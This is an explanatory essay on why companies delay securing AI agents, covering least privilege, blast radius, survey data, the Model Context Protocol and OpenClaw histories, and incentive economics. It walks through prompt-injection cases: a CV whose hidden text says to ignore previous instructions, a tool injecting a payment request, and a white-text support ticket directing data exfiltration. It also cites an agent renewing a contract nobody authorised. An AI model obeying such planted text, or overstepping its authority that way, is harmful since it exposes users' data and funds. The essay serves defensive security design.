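# Why companies delay securing AI agents, and how to build security in from the start

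## What agent security is, and what it means to design it in

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, fix code and search internal records. Agent security is the practice of limiting the harm agents can do, whether the model makes a mistake or an outsider manipulates it. Most of its ideas come from older branches of computer security, especially access control. Agents differ from ordinary programs in that almost any text they read can change what they do next.

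In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, released guidance on adopting AI agents jointly with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its notice lists privilege escalation (gaining more access than anyone meant to give) and gaps in accountability among the new risks. Both depend heavily on designers' choices about which accounts the agent can use, what it can read and where it can send information. A company can make those choices while it is still deciding what the agent is for, or put them off until customers rely on the product.

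### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts. The model does the reasoning. The harness is the software around the model that holds the agent's instructions and guardrails. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or an expense system. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and networks it can reach there.

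These parts work in a loop. The model plans a step, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this until it finishes the task or needs a person. Anthropic's example is an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. With permission, it reads the policy and changes its plan. The user did not mention that document at the start, but its contents now influence what the agent does.

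The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool request, the harness makes the call, usually with a credential (a password, key or temporary token that identifies the caller). It then adds the reply to the model's context, which is the text the model uses to work out its next step. That context can contain the company's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email together. A harness does not isolate the agent by itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, points out that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

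### Access without authorisation

A valid credential gets an agent into a system but doesn't show that anyone authorised what the agent does there. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep working. Every technical check may pass, because the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody authorised the agent to do. An employee would probably have recognised the renewal as a new commitment and asked first, and a conventional program would have stopped because renewal was outside its rules.

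In 2026, attackers used Meta's AI-assisted support tool to get into Instagram accounts. The tool could send password reset links to people who had lost access to their accounts. Attackers requested links for other people's accounts, and the tool sent them to the attackers' own email addresses, according to Zack Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026). The attackers could then enter any account whose owner had not switched on two-factor authentication. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. That total may be somewhat high. In a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta called its count for that state an upper bound because some owners may have reset their own passwords.

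The same letter, Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), maintains that the tool "functioned as intended". Meta attributes the fault to a separate piece of code that should have compared the address in the request with the address on file. A more suspicious model might have turned away some of the attackers, but a working address check would have rejected every mismatched request, however persuasive the attacker.

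### Prompt injection

The Instagram attackers made their requests openly, but in a prompt injection the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the system, because the recruiter feeds the CV to the model.

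David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to correct a comparison many security professionals find natural, between prompt injection and SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and values apart so that the database can never interpret a value as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one) from all the text so far, instructions and data alike. Developers can reduce the risk by marking untrusted passages or training the model to give them less weight. But David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security,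 a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to act on its behalf.

Models have become much harder to attack since then. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that, among its agent safety tests, Claude Opus 5 had improved most in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, and on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained partly because its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. But PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini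 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security vendor and has an interest in that result, as Anthropic does in its own.

It seems that injection now fails most of the time against the best models, but that a determined attacker with a new method can still get through. Stopping most attempts may not be enough for a system that accepts messages from the public, because attackers can keep trying. Even perfect resistance to injection would not have prevented the invoice agent's failure, which involved no attacker. Anthropic tells customers that its safeguards are "not a guarantee" and asks them to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent.

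### Least privilege and blast radius

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access and actions its task needs. A companion rule, complete mediation, means checking authorisation on every access, not only the first. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces both rules to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. It gives the example of a travel-planning agent arranging five days in Paris. A compromised flight-search tool returns its results with an instruction to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker. An agent that holds the user's payment details throughout the task may make the payment. The paper proposes leaving outside contact to a temporary agent that receives only the data its task requires and disappears afterwards.

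David C relays a simple rule for limiting an agent to the access its task needs when that task includes reading messages from strangers. The rule, which came out of an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. No company would let a random correspondent use its internal tools, so a model reading that correspondent's email should not have them either.

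Specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training body, similarly recommend filtering records by the user's permissions before any reach the model, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They also warn against letting one agent combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Companies can take these measures with existing techniques. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI laboratories, lists least privilege and sandboxing (running a program inside a closed-off environment) among the established practices for companies deploying agents.

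OpenAI measures what such limits achieve by distinguishing what an agent can reach from the damage it can do. The *reachable surface* is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send data to. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible with controls in place. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome the agent can cause before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision.

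An agent's blast radius is the harm it could still do, by mistake or manipulation, with all enforced controls working. Only enforced controls shrink it. A payment system that rejects transfers above a threshold is an enforced control. A second model that reviews transfers and recommends caution is advisory, and so is an instruction telling the agent never to reveal other customers' data. As the Amazon and SANS guidance puts it, "The model is never the control". Advisory measures make harm less likely but don't limit how much the agent could do.

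### Design constraints and compliance checkboxes

A design constraint is a security requirement that a company sets before it chooses features and enforces outside the model, so that it holds even when the model makes a mistake. A compliance checkbox is security work done to satisfy an auditor or buyer, whether or not it lowers risk. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the protection holds when the model is mistaken or manipulated, and whether anyone has checked.

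Meta's tool shows why the test needs its second half. The address check was correctly assigned to ordinary code outside the model, but it did not work, and attackers had about six weeks before Meta found out. OpenAI advises planting harmful instructions in otherwise useful content, following them to the system they would affect, and confirming that the boundary there limits the outcome. But if the model ignores the planted instructions, the boundary hasn't been tested. Somebody also has to make the forbidden request directly, with the agent's own credential, and check whether the boundary blocks it.

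### Two support agents and one malicious ticket

Suppose two vendors sell customer-support agents built on the same model, and a buyer sends both the same security questionnaire. Does the agent have its own credential? Does the vendor encrypt customer data, log every action, test for prompt injection, and have a written policy on least privilege? Both vendors truthfully answer yes to every question.

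The broad agent's credential lets it read every customer record, and its mail tool can send to any address. When the narrow agent receives a ticket, a separate service issues it a credential that works only for that case. The narrow agent can only write a draft, which an employee reads and sends.

A ticket comes in about a double charge. Below the complaint is a paragraph in white text on a white background, written to look like a note from the billing team. It tells the agent to retrieve the records of everyone charged that day and email them to an outside address for reconciliation. Assume that this time the model in both products mistakes the note for a genuine instruction.

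In the broad agent, the harness passes the query to the database. The credential is valid, so the database returns several thousand records. The harness then calls the mail tool, which sends them to the attacker. The log records both actions accurately and encryption protects the data in transit, but neither prevents the theft. Staff may discover it the next morning, but they cannot recall the message.

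In the narrow agent, the model produces the same query, but the database returns an error because the credential covers only one case. The agent also has no mail tool to call. At worst, it writes an odd draft containing the details of that case's customer, which are the attacker's own if they opened the ticket under their own name.

| | Broad agent | Narrow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Every customer record; any email address | One case; a folder of drafts |
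| Effective blast radius | Disclosure of the whole customer database | Disclosure of one case, or a harmful reply that an employee approves |
| Maximum completed effect | Records mailed to an outsider | An unsent draft |

The narrow agent still carries some risk. An employee in a hurry could approve a draft that links to a fake payment page. If the service that issues credentials accepts whatever account number the ticket contains without checking it, an attacker can open a case in someone else's name, which is close to what happened at Instagram. The agent also needs both of its limits. OpenAI discusses an agent that reads sensitive customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each message. Approval controls which messages are sent, but the agent has already read the data, which may still leave by some other permitted path.

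The one-case credential also shows what it means to set a requirement before choosing features. Suppose the vendor later wants the narrow agent to tell customers whether others have reported the same fault. The agent cannot search other people's tickets, so the vendor has to keep that limit and build the feature another way, perhaps with a service that returns only a count.

The two approaches can coexist in one product, even in one control. A vendor might introduce the one-case credential only because a large buyer insisted on it, and the database would still reject the malicious query. David C aligns the steps he recommends with a published standard from ETSI, a European standards body, so a company following that standard to satisfy an auditor could end up with real limits on what its agent can do. The questionnaire in this example failed to distinguish the two vendors because of the questions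 it contained. A buyer who wanted to tell them apart could ask what the database returns when the agent uses its credential to request another customer's record, and when somebody last tested this.

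## How far security trails the deployment of agents

Measuring the delay directly would require knowing when each agent went live and when somebody limited what it could do. In the main surveys of 2026, managers instead reported which agents they run and which controls they have. Their answers show the share of companies with a gap at one moment, but not how long the gap lasts. The histories of two widely used pieces of agent software, the Model Context Protocol and OpenClaw, are more useful for that.

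### What managers report

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 62 per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. That figure may overstate the problem for agents, because "AI tools" can include chatbots and people tend to agree with statements put to them, but respondents may also have been reluctant to admit their own fault. In the same survey, 70 per cent said they now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Although 84 per cent said they could see how AI systems access their data, only 49 per cent could audit every action an agent takes.

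*Uncovering the Hidden Risks of the AI Race* (2026) reports a survey of 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, all already using or piloting AI. Ninety per cent reported pressure to loosen access controls so that AI-driven automation would work, though only about 20 per cent called the pressure strong. The polling firm Censuswide ran the survey for Delinea, which sells software for controlling the accounts and credentials that people and programs use.

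Fewer than a third of respondents to Delinea's survey said they consistently enforce security requirements when these conflict with business speed. A quarter grant exceptions case by case. Another quarter either switch controls off temporarily or give agents standing access, which stays on even when the agent is idle. About 11 per cent said people bypass the controls through shadow adoption, where staff use agents that the security team has not approved and cannot see.

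Postman, which sells tools for building APIs (the interfaces through which one program calls another), surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports that a quarter of the organisations have agents calling their APIs in production. About four in ten respondents have not worked out how credentials should work for agents, and only 9 per cent have a process for retiring an agent. But three-quarters of the organisations have no agents in production, and a company isn't late in settling credentials for agents it doesn't run. Stronger evidence of a lag is that three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program, because a company can't cut off a misbehaving agent separately if the agent has no separate identity.

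Better organisation doesn't seem to solve this. Companies that call themselves "API-first", meaning they design the interface before the software around it, are more likely to keep a list of their agents and name an owner for each. They also run more agents, and 43.2 per cent of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0 per cent of companies that aren't API-first at all. Postman warns that this is a correlation, and that the API-first group over-represents executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do day to day.

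*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey that asked about least privilege, conducted by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) and sponsored by Cequence, a security vendor. The 202 respondents came from organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Although 94 per cent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7 per cent provisioned agents with least privilege, and 34.2 per cent checked authorisation when the agent acted. The others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access.

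It is also often unclear who is responsible for agents. Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff, and 38 per cent said their organisation had not clearly defined who was responsible for monitoring AI (Palmer, 2026, *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*).

### How wording and sponsorship shape the figures

Perhaps the most quoted figure of the year is 14.4 per cent, from a report by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing APIs and agents. Secondary accounts differ on what it measures. Dumbris (2026), in *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval*, takes it as the share of agents that went through complete security and IT approval. TinyFish, an AI company, takes it as the share of respondents who say that all their agents go live with full approval. If a company fully approved 99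 of its 100 agents, those 99 would count towards the figure on Dumbris's reading, but the company would not count at all on TinyFish's. The figure supports the claim that 85.6 per cent of agents lack full approval only if Dumbris is right.

The accounts also differ on the sample. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* reports a sample of 919 executives and practitioners. The method note in Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) reports a sample of 750 people, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK, all in senior technology jobs at firms with 250 or more employees. The polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed them in December 2025.

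Gravitee also announced that large firms in the two countries run three million agents, 47 per cent of them neither actively monitored nor secured. The three million is an estimate, made by multiplying the sample average of 36.9 agents per firm by roughly 85,000 firms of that size. A few respondents with very large fleets could have raised that average considerably. *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Gravitee put the total at 7,239,650 in June 2026. Growth that fast is possible, but a survey of 750 people can't produce a total accurate to the last agent.

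The wording of survey questions affects incident figures just as much. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in late 2025 and got about half of Gravitee's figure.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | 750 | A security or privacy incident, experienced or suspected | 88% |
| Zorz | 1,100 | An AI-related security issue or warning sign | About 75% |
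| Mascellino | 202 | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 445 | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Mascellino | 202 | An agent acting out of scope, with measurable impact | 29% |

The samples also differ, so the wording does not explain the whole spread. But the share falls as the definition gets stricter, and sponsors choose both the definition and the headline number. Delinea (2026) led its press release with the 90 per cent who reported any pressure, not the 20 per cent who reported strong pressure. The Cloud Security Alliance did its own analysis, but it discloses that Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire. Most of the other sponsors also sell a remedy for the problem they measured, so agreement among their surveys is weaker confirmation than agreement among organisations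 with different interests would be.

Some vendor-funded surveys report less alarming results. Token Security funded another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which drew 418 responses in January 2026. Of those respondents, 53 per cent let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but keep human review for riskier ones, 24 per cent keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13 per cent run agents with full autonomy. Enforcement looks weaker when an agent exceeds its scope. In that case, 38 per cent require human approval, 24 per cent require a log entry, and 11 per cent block the action automatically.

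Security concerns also stop some agents altogether, and surveys of running agents tend to miss those. In EMA's sample, companies had paused indefinitely or dropped about 30 per cent of their agent pilots. Security concerns were a major factor in 48.5 per cent of those stalls, or roughly one in seven of all pilots. Many of the abandoned pilots kept their credentials and production access. In Okta's *Survey* of 150 decision-makers in January 2026, 69 per cent said that security concerns slow their adoption of agents, although Okta sells identity software and benefits from that answer too. In Delinea's survey, 34 per cent reported delayed releases or AI projects because of friction or misconfiguration in identity controls.

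*The agent security gap*, a June 2026 survey by the technology publisher VentureBeat, provides a check from outside the security trade. It covered 107 organisations with more than 100 employees. About a third gave every agent its own identity, and three in ten isolated their riskiest agents. Postman also found that about a third of companies gave each agent an identity. The share was higher among EMA's larger firms, 54.5 per cent of which required unique identities and enforced the rule.

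Security does lag behind deployment, but how far depends on the control. Most companies seem to have some human review of risky actions. Roughly a third have stricter measures, such as least privilege or a separate identity for every agent, with large firms ahead on identity. That estimate relies mainly on people describing their own companies. The fact that 94 per cent trust their agents' permissions suggests that these descriptions can be too favourable.

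### What developers disclose and what researchers build

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to record 45 fields of information on each of 30 widely used general-purpose agents, as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the fields cover safety, evaluation and social impact, a broader category than security. The researchers, most of them at universities, found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in this category. The category accounts for less than a fifth of all 1,350 entries in the index, but well over half of the 227 for which the researchers found nothing.

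The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on outside testing for 23 agents. Only four agents had a safety document covering the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Nine agents had documented sandboxing or a similar form of isolation, while another nine had no documented guardrails. By contrast, 25 agents had at least one documented compliance standard.

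An empty entry means only that the developer published nothing, and it may still have tested its agent. HubSpot, for example, had a security firm carry out penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in) on its agent platform, but gave no method or results. Staufer and colleagues also gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies sent substantive comments. The Index therefore can't establish how many agents launched untested, but it does show that a customer choosing among these products at the end of 2025 could seldom find out whether an agent had been tested. The gaps were worst for enterprise agents, with 66 per cent of their safety entries blank, against 44 per cent for chat agents.

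Academic prototypes have a similar imbalance. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026 on agents that do security work such as finding vulnerabilities, testing networks and repairing code. Thirteen per cent of the papers described a layer that enforces guardrails or policy, while 95 per cent described fully autonomous operation. In 8 per cent, a person monitored the agent or reviewed its results, and in 5 per cent, a person had to act at particular points, such as approving a command. The last three figures overlap because a system can run in more than one mode.

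Nie and colleagues conclude that the field has built agents that can act but "not yet agents whose authority is bounded or whose behavior is auditable". This is partly excusable because these are research systems, and many of them ran against simulated networks or practice targets where an error harms nobody. The review also recorded only what each paper describes, so it would miss a guardrail that the researchers used but did not write up. Still, even security researchers built agents' ability to act before the means to limit or audit it, and they had no sales targets to meet, so commercial pressure, which the next section covers, is probably not the whole cause.

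### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Developers had been writing a separate connector for each pairing of an application and a service. With MCP, the owner of a service can write one server that any compatible agent can call. The first version of the specification had no standard way for a server to check who was calling or what the caller was allowed to do. Anthropic acknowledged this in the specification, left implementers to agree on their own methods, and said it was considering how to add a standard one.

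That order of work was reasonable because early MCP servers mostly ran on the user's own computer, where the application that needed them started them and they could get credentials locally. Authorisation became urgent when companies wanted to host servers that agents could reach over the internet. A revision dated 26 March 2025, four months after the release, added an optional authorisation framework based on OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user grant an application limited access to an account without handing over a password.

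Aaron Parecki, who works on the OAuth standards, argued in April 2025 that the design led each MCP server to issue its own access tokens, although companies already had central systems for that. The same month, Simon Willison warned that a malicious server could put a prompt injection in a tool's description. He attributed this weakness to combining tools with untrusted text rather than to the protocol itself, so no authorisation scheme would fix it.

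A revision dated 18 June 2025, when the MCP standard was seven months old, addressed Parecki's point. It separated the server that holds the data from the service that issues tokens, and it required the agent's software to name the server each token is for, so that a malicious server could not obtain a token meant for another. The delay in products was often longer, because each server's owner still had to adopt the new rules or decide not to. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found MCP support in 20 of their 30 agents.

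### OpenClaw

OpenClaw went through a similar sequence in weeks. Peter Steinberger published the open-source personal agent in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot and renamed it twice in January 2026. It runs on the user's own machine, remembers earlier sessions, and changes files and executes commands without asking. Delinea recounts that in late January, researchers at the security firm Censys saw the number of copies reachable from the internet grow from 1,000 to 21,000 in a week. That count covers reachable copies, whether or not anyone had broken into them. Delinea also cites a Trend Micro report that employees at one in five organisations had installed OpenClaw without IT approval.

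The agent's control panel lacked dependable access control. In January, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed that strangers could open some users' panels and reach the credentials and conversations inside. The software trusted connections that appeared to come from the same machine, and a common way of hosting it made outside visitors look local. At the end of January, a new release removed the option of running the agent's gateway without a password or token. Researchers had also found malicious add-ons in the project's public collection, and in February the project began checking add-ons with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. O'Reilly joined the project as a security adviser.

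Steinberger defended OpenClaw as a free hobby project that needed careful configuration and was not yet meant for non-technical people. Its documentation warned that no setup was perfectly secure. That is a fair position for a volunteer sharing an experiment with other programmers, but installing the agent took little skill, and nothing restricted it to programmers. Gerald Auger, who heads the training company Simply Cyber, described to Delinea an imaginary accountant called Carl who pastes in one command and gets an agent running with all of his permissions. If Carl gives it his credentials, Auger said, the security team can't tell from the network whether Carl or the agent is at work.

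## Why feature work wins before launch

Even researchers with no sales targets gave agents the ability to act before they built ways to limit them. One reason may be that the results of feature work are easier to see than those of security work. When a team shows its manager the past two weeks' progress, one engineer might demonstrate that the company's support agent can now issue refunds. Another might have replaced the agent's broad database credential with one that works only for a single case, but the agent looks the same on screen. That engineer could stage an attack and show it failing, but the real attacks that the new credential will stop haven't happened yet, and hardly anyone will notice when they fail.

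*Not getting incentives right can kill a security initiative*, an essay in the security industry newsletter Venture in Security, suggests looking at what gets people promoted and what gets them fired. Product teams win promotion by shipping quickly, so a security review is an obstacle to them. IT staff try to close every access request at once because the person asking wants it immediately. Most breaches start with mundane lapses in those departments, such as a contractor's access that nobody revoked, but in most companies only the head of security has a target for reducing risk. This is one practitioner's opinion, without data, but it fits with the pressure to loosen access controls that managers reported in Delinea's survey.

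Product managers and security teams can also disagree about whether a result is good. *Why AI has made security hard*, from another practitioner's newsletter, Frankly Speaking, describes an agent that resolves a customer's ticket 90 per cent of the time. The product managers are delighted, but the head of security sees a vulnerability. Both can be right, because ordinary customers run into failures at random and most do little harm, while an attacker looks for a harmful failure and repeats it. A team can tolerate some of the model's mistakes if it has limited the damage the agent can do, so the newsletter goes too far in concluding that security teams have to be right every time. But those limits don't show up in a demonstration either.

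### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and pay for it. (The "agent" in the title is a person who works for someone else, not software.) They discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to teach the tested skills at the expense of things that tests measure badly, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

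In the model, an employee's pay depends on output:

pay = a + b × (measured output)

Here a is a fixed salary and b is the reward for each unit of output. The employee divides her effort between two tasks, but the employer can measure the output of only one. We'll call the measured task features and the other security. In the simplest version, an hour of one is as tiring as an hour of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people don't mind a certain amount of work, say 40 hours a week, and will do that much without a bonus.

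If b is zero, the employee works her 40 hours and has no reason to prefer one task to the other, so her manager can ask for 30 hours of features and 10 of security and get them. Once b is above zero, every hour she moves from security to features raises her pay without adding to her work, so she moves all ten. If b is higher, she may work overtime, but she will spend that time on features too. This happens even if she is hardworking and her manager sincerely wants those ten hours of security.

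The shift is less extreme if the tasks are only partly interchangeable, perhaps because she tires of doing the same thing all week. For an employee who is indifferent to risk, the best reward is then:

b = (value of one more hour on features) − (value of one more hour on security) × (hours of security displaced)

Suppose an extra hour of feature work is worth $200 to the company, an extra hour of security work is worth $300, and each extra hour on features takes half an hour away from security. The company should reward the extra feature hour with $50 rather than $200, because it loses $150 of security work. If the employee dislikes risk and the measure of output is noisy, the best reward is even lower.

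Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a stronger conclusion for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner could offer a bonus for finishing on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract of this form has no bonus.

For a team building an AI agent, b stands for any reward that depends on visible output, including promotion, praise from an executive or another year's funding. The model fits only loosely, because few engineers are paid per feature, and Holmstrom and Milgrom thought it best suited to piece rates and commissions over periods of up to about a year. The builder result doesn't apply, because an agent with no security can still sell well. The more general result probably does apply, namely that the harder security is to measure, the less a company should reward features alone.

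Some security work is easy to count, such as the number of staff who have completed training. By the same reasoning, we would expect staff to drift towards that work and away from harder questions, such as whether the agent needs a mail tool. But rewarding features can also help security. If the company has a shared service that issues narrow credentials, and using it is quicker than writing new login code, engineers in a hurry will use it. Extra time on features then improves security instead of taking time away from it, so the company has reason to reward features more. The conflict between feature work and security therefore depends partly on the tools engineers have, as well as on how the company pays and promotes them.

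### The capability trap

The multitask model covers a single choice about how to divide effort. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes what happens when people under pressure make that choice repeatedly. It draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked, in industries including cars, semiconductors and telecommunications. Its title comes from an engineer at a car company.

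In their account, output depends on how long people work and on *capability*, which is how much they produce per hour. A 20 per cent longer week may raise output by 20 per cent, but only while the overtime lasts. A better process raises the output of every later hour. But improvement takes from a few months for the machines in a workshop to several years for product development, and capability decays when nobody maintains it.

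The trap starts when a team delivers less than its managers want. The managers apply pressure, and people work longer. When they run out of hours, they cut the time they spend on maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises because capability hasn't fallen yet, an interval Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period". Then capability erodes and output drops, often below where it began, so the managers apply more pressure to a team that now has even less time to repair what it neglected. If a team invests in improvement instead, its output falls at first, because people spend less time on production, and rises later.

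One company in the study wanted a library of designs and software that its engineers could reuse. Engineers finished their own projects sooner if they skipped the documentation, so the library never filled up. Something similar could easily happen with agents. Suppose a team is late and gives its agent an administrator's credential instead of waiting for colleagues to finish a service that issues credentials with limited access. The demonstration works the next morning. To meet the launch date, the manager then borrows two engineers from the unfinished service. It still isn't ready when the next team needs it, so that team takes the same shortcut. A year later, launches are late because security reviews take so long, since nobody is sure what the agents can reach.

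Managers often don't see that they are in the trap. Repenning and Sterman explain that people tend to look for causes close to the effect in time and place. When a machine operator produces defective parts, the manager can see the operator, but the poor training or skipped maintenance behind the defects may have happened months earlier. The manager may then blame the operator's character instead of the situation, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error.

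Pressure then seems to prove the manager right. In Repenning and Sterman's illustration, a manager who needs six more productive hours a week from each worker pushes harder. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager assumes all six came from extra effort and so overestimates the benefit of being tough threefold. When output later falls, the manager concludes that people have slacked off again.

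Workers help hide the real cause. Engineers at one firm called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects, hoping someone else's would come to light first. Companies also promoted people who rescued troubled projects, and once those people became senior managers, they tended to favour others like themselves.

A manager who discovers the administrator's credential will probably blame the engineer, which is partly fair because the engineer chose to use it. But replacing or retraining that engineer changes little, because another engineer with the same deadline and the same unfinished service would quite likely have done the same.

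Repenning and Sterman developed the theory from case studies and simulations. They didn't test it on software security, where the link between neglect and falling output may be weaker. Managers can see that something is wrong when a neglected machine eventually makes bad parts, but a neglected access control may cause the team no trouble until an attacker finds it. If security reviews don't slow the team down, its output never falls and the vicious circle is never completed. The team keeps launching on time while its risk builds up, and its managers get even less warning than the factory managers did.

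### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A company is about to launch a customer-support agent. Giving the agent narrow credentials first would cost $300,000 in delayed revenue and cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. An incident costs $10 million, of which the company bears $4 million and people outside it, mostly customers whose records leak, bear $6 million. For simplicity, there is at most one incident a year, the chances stay constant, and money in the third year is worth as much as money now.

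The work lowers the chance of an incident by six percentage points, which is worth $600,000 a year to everyone together (6% of $10 million) and $240,000 a year to the company (6% of $4 million).

| Whose losses count, and for how long | Expected saving | Saving minus the $300,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, three years | $1,800,000 | $1,500,000 |
| The company's, three years | $720,000 | $420,000 |
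| Everyone's, one year | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| The company's, one year | $240,000 | −$60,000 |

A manager judged on this year's results looks at the bottom row and delays the security work. With these numbers, it takes both the short horizon and the shifted cost to cause the delay. If the company bore the whole $10 million loss, the work would pay for itself within the year. If the company judged her over three years, the work would be worth doing even though most of the loss falls on others. The company breaks even on the work after 15 months, which is too late for a manager who expects to have a different job by then.

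An executive will learn only slowly from experience whether her agent is secure. The chance of an incident in a given year is 10 per cent without the security work and 4 per cent with it, so a quiet year is likely either way. If she starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to be either kind, one quiet year should raise the probability that it is the safer kind from 50 per cent to 51.6 per cent. She would need 22 quiet years in a row to reach 80 per cent. She would learn more from an incident, which should raise the probability that the agent is the riskier kind to 71 per cent, but by then the company would already have been harmed.

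A manager who skips the security work has a 73 per cent chance of going three years without an incident. Doing the work raises that chance to 88 per cent, but the manager then has to explain a later launch. Managers can learn much faster by testing the agent's limits directly, which gives an answer within minutes.

### Shipping first and securing later

Competition often doesn't punish a company that neglects security. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, explained why in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*. He argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do.

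Anderson's explanation begins with network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. When software developers believed that the PC would outsell the Mac, they wrote for the PC first, and the larger choice of programs then led more customers to buy PCs. Software also costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, and customers who have built their work around one product find it expensive to switch. One firm tends to dominate such markets, so arriving early can matter more than having a good product. Anderson attributed the philosophy of "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", often associated with Microsoft, to these advantages, and called it "perfectly rational behaviour" in many such markets.

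Security can also deter the developers a platform needs. Compulsory access controls make programs harder to write, so a platform owner competing for developers has a reason to leave them out or make them easy to bypass. Users then bear the consequences of weaker security.

An agent platform has some of the same features, since it becomes more useful as developers connect more tools to it. A vendor that requires a separate narrow permission for each tool makes more work for those developers than a rival that accepts one broad credential. This follows from Anderson's reasoning and isn't evidence about any particular vendor. The history of MCP supports it only in part, because there was a reasonable technical reason for adding authorisation late. Open standards like MCP also make it easier for customers to switch between agents, which reduces the value of an early lead.

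Anderson's account applies less to companies that build agents for their own staff. These companies have no market to capture, so any pressure to rush must come from something else, such as a target for cutting costs.

### Buyers who can't tell the difference

Even a vendor willing to launch later may struggle to charge for the extra security. Anderson explains this with the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. At that price, owners of good cars won't sell, so the cars on offer are all bad. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000.

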